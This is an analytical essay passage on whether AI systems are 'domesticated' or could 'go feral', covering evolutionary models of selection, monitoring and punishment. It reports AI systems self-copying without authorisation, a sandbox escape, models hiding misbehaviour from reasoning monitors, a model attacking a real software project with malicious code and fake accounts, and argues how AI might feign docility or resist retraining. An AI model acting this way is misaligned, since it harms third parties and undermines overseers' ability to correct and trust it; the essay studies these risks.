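In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control which systems are copied. In their ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves and the open environment does the selecting. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chose among the programs, and parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. The three researchers conclude that blind selection can produce cheating and manipulation in very simple systems, so an AI would not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's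 *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they compare this to the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain.

Unlike Hendrycks, they don't claim that AI already evolves this way, only that some techniques are getting close. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises. He is right about this example by both sides' definitions, because the program automates the breeder's work but people still set the criteria for selection.

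Their more serious objection is that developers select AI systems for intelligence, and humans control other species because they are more intelligent. Farmers, by contrast, bred animals for milk, fur or size, none of which helps an animal escape human control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control.

Comparisons with chess programs and bred animals do not settle whether AI systems are domesticated. A chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes and runs software can affect much more than its assigned task. Breeders have selected some animals, such as the tame foxes, for being easy to control, so it is possible to select for docility alongside other traits. But AI developers have difficulty measuring docility as reliably as they measure ability. A fox that resents handling will usually flee or bite, whereas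 an AI system may behave well in every test and badly in a situation nobody tested.

They also disagree about whether AI still counts as domesticated when it has many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Some users will select for addictive conversation, and others for skill at evading filters or attacking computers. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of uncoordinated farmers also produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds, and that people with such varied aims are unlikely to converge on one selfish type of AI. He is right that this selection isn't blind. But domestication is reassuring only if the breeders want docile systems, and many of these breeders want something else.

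Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. In July the journal published *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports them, since a model that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has a 99 percent chance of completing a 10,000-task test without such a failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour. That is true, but a dog with a rare flaw can hurt only the people near it, whereas a developer may run millions of copies of one flawed model.

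The July reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security holes to copy themselves without authorisation. Müller and his co-authors acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. They argue that the abilities make it possible to move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario, and that the risk justifies regulation before anyone can be sure of it.

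Boudry distrusts that precautionary argument because excessive caution can also do harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for premature deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified rice for blindness and stunted growth. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he expects some AI systems to eventually go feral through accident or malice. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon this might happen and how much damage it would do.

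Müller and his co-authors compare imperfect containment to antibiotics. If defenders destroy 99 percent of the copies, the survivors will tend to be those best at evading destruction, and their descendants will inherit the advantage. Boudry expects docile AI systems to hunt down feral ones in an arms race that neither side wins for good, like the decades-long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. That history is less reassuring than he suggests. *The Selfish Machine?*, which he wrote with Friederich, describes most computer viruses as replicators with no source of mutation, whereas a feral AI that could rewrite itself and pass on the changes would have one.

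### What would count as going feral

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to make the dispute measurable. They would check an AI system, including the tools and memory around the model, for five properties:

- It can create copies of itself without human help.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist in later copies.
- It has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting or retraining itself.
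- Something favours some variants over others, whether a benchmark, a market or success at avoiding deletion.
- It has access to outside resources, such as cloud computers or robots.

The self-copying experiments are relevant to the first and last of these. They don't show that copies change, pass on the changes and compete over many generations. If investigators found a population outside its developers' control in which modified copies were outlasting unmodified ones, the warning about an ecosystem scenario would be correct. If escaped copies kept disappearing as soon as people closed the accounts they ran on, Boudry's more relaxed view would gain support. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of what each version inherits, which would help investigators tell these cases apart.

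The same criteria separate going feral from merely escaping. A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On the reader's account, this was a serious failure of control. It would count as going feral only if the agents had also left copies that kept reproducing.

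Such incidents do count against a different claim of Boudry's, that current systems want nothing and would wait forever for a prompt. This describes a chatbot fairly well, but it is less true of an agent that works for hours towards a goal and finds its own intermediate steps, even if the goal didn't come from natural selection.

### Breeding and training compared

The whole exchange treats developers as breeders, but most of what a model learns comes from gradient descent, a procedure that changes one model directly. The training program gives the model a batch of examples and computes an error score, L. It then calculates how L would change if each weight were slightly larger, which is the gradient, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

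new weights = old weights − η × gradient of L

Here η is the size of the step. If a model has a single weight, w, equal to 1, and its error is (w − 3)², the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With η at 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, which is closer to the ideal value of 3. Training a real model repeats this step many times with billions of weights.

A fox breeder starts with a population that already varies and keeps some animals in each generation while rejecting the rest, whereas gradient descent has no population and rejects no candidates. However, *Genes did misalignment first*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers to conditions worked out by Oly Sourbut under which natural selection and gradient descent produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The intuition is that if offspring differ from their parents by tiny random amounts in every direction, and the better ones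 leave more descendants, the population average moves roughly in the direction of the gradient.

Optimists argue that the differences between training and breeding make training the better tool. Like breeders, developers decide which environments to put a model in and which behaviour to reward. But developers can adjust every weight after each batch of examples, while a breeder must wait for a useful variant to be born. A language model can also represent an idea such as "what people would want from a companion", and a dog's genome does not. Most dogs rarely attack people even though breeders had only crude methods, so optimists expect training to produce docile systems more reliably.

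This argument is good on the question of precision. But a model can represent what people want without acting on it, and precise training helps only if developers reward the right behaviour. If they reward flattery by mistake, gradient descent will efficiently train the model to flatter. The gentleness of dogs is also weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave if it had a dog's attachment to people and the power to rearrange their lives.

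Breeding better describes what happens between versions. Developers train several candidates, compare them, release some and abandon others, then reuse the data, methods and sometimes the weights of the successful ones, so the versions form a lineage. If a company's models become more docile over several releases, gradient descent may have made each one more docile, or the company may have kept the candidates that happened to be docile, which is the only one of the two processes that is selection in the breeder's sense.

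Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems face no pressure to survive. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, since training does not reward a model for surviving. Drexler's point also weakens the domestication analogy, because breeders select whole animals.

### What comes with agreeableness

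Domestication is said to bring changes that breeders did not select for, and training AI systems to be agreeable may have side effects too. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that AI systems survive by being useful to people, which makes them submissive rather than domineering. He thinks the more realistic danger is sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with them. A sycophantic chatbot can confirm a person's delusions and make them more extreme, and he attributes cases of paranoia, psychosis and suicide to this encouragement.

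Sycophancy is a poor match for floppy ears, however. Developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback, which makes them more likely to give the kinds of responses that people liked. If people like agreement, this training rewards it directly, whereas Belyaev's team never selected foxes for their ears. Sycophancy is closer to an excess of the selected trait, like a dog bred for friendliness that never leaves its owner alone. Heylighen discusses the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. User approval is a measure of helpfulness, but a system can increase approval without being more helpful.

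*Feralisation* argues that training for harmlessness penalises a system for stating its own interests or accepting conflict, and so teaches it to conceal its internal state. This concealment would be closer to an unselected side effect. The essay offers no experiment to support the argument, and it assumes that the system has something to conceal.

Another candidate is simplicity. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses what happens when independent units merge into a larger one, as single cells did when they formed bodies. In such mergers, the units have repeatedly become simpler. Intelligent units may be more useful to the whole, but simpler ones are easier to control. An AI system that directs many specialised models might favour simple components for the same reason.

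This resembles the smaller brains of domestic animals, but the proposed cause is different. The units become simpler because a larger whole controls what they experience, which doesn't require selection for friendliness. Developers are also still working to make individual models more capable, and this opposite trend is the one that worries Müller and his co-authors.

Researchers could test whether AI systems have a counterpart to the domestication syndrome by adapting the three conditions that Lord and colleagues applied to the foxes. This would be easier with AI than with foxes, because a developer can start two training runs from identical weights and reward agreeableness in only one. The developer could then check whether a given trait is more common in the models trained to be agreeable, and whether, among those models, it is more common in the more agreeable ones.

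Comparing commercial chatbots would be much less informative. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of human writing and borrow one another's methods, so a shared trait may come from a common source, much as the farm foxes may have inherited their white patches from a few founders. AI also has no known equivalent of the neural crest, which might link the traits of tame animals. The same weights in a neural network contribute to many behaviours, so training one behaviour can alter others, but this gives no reason to expect the same side effects in every model.

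## Selection by punishment, in humans and in AI

In Wrangham's theory, the members of a group identified and removed their own bullies, a central point that the comparison with breeding leaves out. Applying the theory to AI means asking what happens to a population of systems when someone detects the offenders and stops them from spreading.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models selection by punishment. It shows how accurately people would have to identify offenders, and what severe punishment does when they make mistakes. It is not a model of self-domestication, because it includes no aggression or coalitions and its AI systems never punish one another. It cites Wrangham and Boehm only once, to connect its analysis of human control with earlier work on enforcement.

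### Selective rescue

The individuals in the model are AI instances, each defined as the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, an instance is either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on financing more instances. An aligned instance gives up a fraction, c, of its earnings to provide a service to people. "Aligned" refers only to an instance's behavior, not its internal goals. Each lineage inherits a probability, f, that an instance acts in the aligned way, and in a large lineage f is also the share of instances that do.

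If nothing else happened, self-directed lineages would always win, because alignment puts a lineage at a disadvantage and a more prosperous humanity helps every lineage equally. But with probability p in each cycle, a failure hits all the instances at once. The cause might be a flaw in their common weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Humans then help an aligned instance recover with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Instances can also recover by themselves. Their capacity to do so is hA, and the human capacity to restore them is hH.

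When rescue is the only reward, a lineage's long-run growth rate is

G(f) = p log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f(2s − 1)hH] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

Here m is the number of new instances that a self-directed instance finances in an ordinary cycle. The logarithms reflect compounding, since one near-total loss can cancel many good cycles. A higher f increases the first term, which covers shared failures, and reduces the second, which covers ordinary cycles. Growth is fastest where the two effects balance, and that gives the aligned share that selection favours:

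f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/(2s − 1)

The favoured share is 0 if the result is below 0 and 1 if it is above 1. The formula applies when s is greater than 0.5. At 0.5, humans help both kinds of instance equally often, so alignment brings no benefit and disappears.

The first term, p/c, is the value of alignment as insurance. The other two terms are subtracted from it. The second accounts for help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third accounts for the AI's ability to manage without help.

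Suppose shared failures occur in 2 percent of cycles (p = 0.02) and alignment costs 5 percent of earnings (c = 0.05). If humans never make mistakes and AI cannot restore itself, the favoured share of aligned instances is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. A lineage with no aligned instances would grow fastest until the first shared failure, then die out. A fully aligned lineage would survive, but it would finance 5 percent fewer new instances in every ordinary cycle. With 40 percent aligned, the reduction is only 2 percent, and enough instances recover after a shared failure for the lineage to continue.

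Suppose s, the accuracy with which people target their help, falls to 0.95, and hA/hH, the AI's capacity to restore itself relative to the human capacity, rises to 0.2. The second term becomes 0.98 × 0.05/0.9, or about 0.05, and the third becomes 0.98 × 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The favoured share drops to about 0.13, mostly because the AI can partly restore itself. With the same p and c, no alignment survives once the AI's capacity reaches about 41 percent of the human capacity, however accurately people target their help. Even if AI depends on people completely, their accuracy must exceed 78 percent for alignment to survive.

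Refusing to rescue an instance is closer to ostracism than to execution. It is fatal to a lineage that cannot otherwise recover, but it matters less as the lineage becomes self-sufficient, just as exile is a weaker threat to someone who can live alone. Rewards in ordinary cycles work better. If people give the instances they favour a bonus worth B times normal earnings, selection favours full alignment whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. In the example with s = 0.95, a bonus of about 5.6 percent would be enough.

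Nobody knows the real values, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they chose for illustration and checked how often the favoured share was high enough to keep humans from dying out as AI became abundant. It was high enough in 2.4 percent of the draws with rescue alone, and in 36.4 percent with a 20 percent bonus. The gap suggests that steady rewards matter more than help in emergencies, though these percentages are not forecasts.

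### When penalties backfire

In the model, an instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed is punished by losing a fraction π of its copies. Evaluators misjudge instances at a rate ε. A lineage can respond in four ways. It can stay self-directed and accept the penalty, or comply at cost c. It can also spend resources on looking aligned while remaining self-directed, which Lo and Zhao call display, or on copying itself outside human control, which they call escape.

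In their example, normal growth falls by 10 percent with compliance, 15 percent with display and 20 percent with escape. Evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time, and there are no shared failures or rewards. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what a self-directed lineage would achieve without penalties.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
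| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliant lineages win only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. A lighter penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of complying. A heavier one hurts compliant lineages because evaluators sometimes punish them by mistake but always pass display lineages.

Better evaluation removes the upper limit. With these values, compliance would beat display at any penalty if the error rate were below about 5.6 percent. But if display were less burdensome than compliance, no penalty could make compliance win. An experiment cited by Lo and Zhao provides some evidence that the danger is real. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it.

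Execution is the heaviest penalty, so by this logic early humans should have become good at pretending. Wrangham agrees to some extent, since he thinks concern for reputation evolved under the same threat. But people in a band of a few dozen watched one another for years, which made errors rarer and pretending harder to keep up.

Control can also end, for instance if AI systems become able to copy themselves without permission. If people then help instances without regard to their behaviour, alignment is only a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is 5 percent per cycle and a human generation spans 50 cycles, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value in one generation. If people continue to base their help on behaviour, the decline can be slow enough to mislead. In simulations of three such cases, the aligned share averaged at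 least 0.87 during the first human generation after control ended, but it was declining toward levels between 0.20 and 0.48, which it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach. Wrangham's theory avoids this problem because the coalitions that punished bullies never went away.

### Feigned docility

An AI system that understands what its developers are selecting for might behave well only to be selected. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection risks circularity, because only an already selfish system would want to deceive anyone, and natural selection was supposed to explain that selfishness. They add that a properly Darwinian version of the objection would need many generations of AI, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trend. They know of no good reason to expect that.

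This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, who argues that competition produces selfishness, but a poor one to the broader worry, because a system doesn't have to be selfish to have a reason to deceive. Suppose a system's goal is to reduce deaths from malaria, and its developers plan to retrain it to write advertisements. Once retrained, it would stop working on malaria, so its goal gives it a reason to avoid retraining, and to look docile if that would help. The same argument applies to almost any goal, however generous. Omohundro (2008) concluded that AI systems will have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise. Boudry and Friederich quote him but treat this argument as outside the scope of their paper, so the charge of circularity doesn't address it.

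Omohundro's argument also applies only if the system cares about something beyond its present task, knows that developers may change it, and can act on that knowledge. A system has little reason to resist change if its goal ends with the task or includes accepting correction. Developers can try to instil such goals, but it is difficult to check that they have succeeded, because a system with a different goal would have a reason to behave as if it had the intended one during the check.

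Feigning can also spread without any motive. The display lineages in Lo and Zhao's model don't reason about evaluators, but variants that happen to look aligned leave more copies. Self-directed behaviour is present from the start, so selfishness doesn't have to build up over generations, and selection favours the forms that evaluators fail to recognise. That gives Boudry and Friederich at least one reason to expect developers to miss selfishness, although the result depends on costs and error rates that Lo and Zhao had to assume.

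### The trait that punishment removes

Executions could reduce reactive aggression while leaving planned violence intact, because a quick temper is hard to hide. A quick-tempered man lashes out when someone insults him, and a man who can keep his temper all his life among people who know him well is, for their purposes, mild. Someone who plans violence can wait until nobody is watching.

The main worry with AI is planned misconduct, in which a system pursues a goal through a long series of harmful steps. This is more dangerous and harder to detect than an outburst, which would be a nuisance but which developers would notice.

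In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an example in a cybersecurity exercise it had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

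In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16 pieces included, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked when they acknowledged, if asked, that this would cause harm.

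This conduct resembles proactive aggression only in that it involved many steps towards a goal. The model was working on a task that people had set, and in many of the simulated attacks it never considered in its written reasoning whether anyone might get hurt. Nothing in the study implies hostility or any other emotion. The study does show that a developer could select models for polite, well-judged answers to questions about harm and still end up with models that cause harm during long tasks.

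The experiment also shows how hard it is to tell compliance from a show of compliance. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks to analyse, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement came from the model more often recognising that it might be in an alignment test. A model that behaves well for that reason isn't necessarily pretending, though the result is weaker evidence of what it would do if it believed nobody was testing it.

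### Who does the selecting

In Wrangham's account, the executioners were part of the population they changed, so their own descendants grew milder too. The executioners were also near-equals of the men they killed.

Developers are outside the population they select from, which gives them powers that no band of hunter-gatherers had. They can test one system thousands of times, read its reasoning and withdraw a whole lineage at once. But this advantage may not last, because they are trying to make each generation of AI more capable than the one before. Early humans did not have this problem, because no bully ever became stronger than every possible coalition against him.

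Lo and Zhao extend their model so that the human selectors are also under selection. Checking how AI behaves puts people at a disadvantage, while others may benefit without doing any checking. If everyone benefits equally, those who don't check leave more descendants, and checking dies out. If the checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it. Wilson raised the same problem about who bears the risk of punishing a bully. Treating the checking of AI as an inherited human trait is odd, because AI changes within months and human generations take decades. But the incentive to leave checking to others doesn't depend on genes. A company that evaluates its systems thoroughly pays the full cost, while its rivals and the public share the benefit.

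People can also lose the ability to punish. Lo and Zhao assume that humans can penalise AI only to the extent that they can manage without it, and that maintaining this independence reduces reproduction. Suppose the reduction is 30 percent, and AI failures that only independent people survive occur in 10 percent of human generations. Selection then favours independence in a third of cases (0.10/0.30). That figure falls as AI becomes more reliable, so dependable systems would gradually weaken people's ability to control them.

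AI systems that policed one another would be closer to the human case in some respects. The police would be near-equals of the offenders, subject to the same selection, and could improve as AI became more capable. But the men in a band were different people, each with his own reasons to fear a bully, whereas copies of one model share the same flaws. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments, for example that a project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant must have an AI maintainer, and another copy might well accept them. Järviniemi and colleagues mention an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Police from a different developer might do better, although models from two companies showed the same gap between what they said and what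 they did.

Policing also requires instances to act together, and Lo and Zhao analyse a related case in which every instance in a lineage takes the same action in each cycle. The lineage can then no longer reduce its risk by mixing aligned and unaligned behaviour, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With the earlier values of p and c and perfect targeting, selection favours full alignment only if the AI's capacity to restore itself is below about 9 percent of the human capacity. If instances act independently, some alignment survives until the AI's capacity reaches 41 percent of the human one.

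It would also matter who made the rules. If people made them and AI systems only enforced them, developers would have automated the breeder's work. If the AI systems made the rules themselves, they might favour the enforcers, as some of the norms in Wrangham's theory did, and leave harm to humans unpunished.
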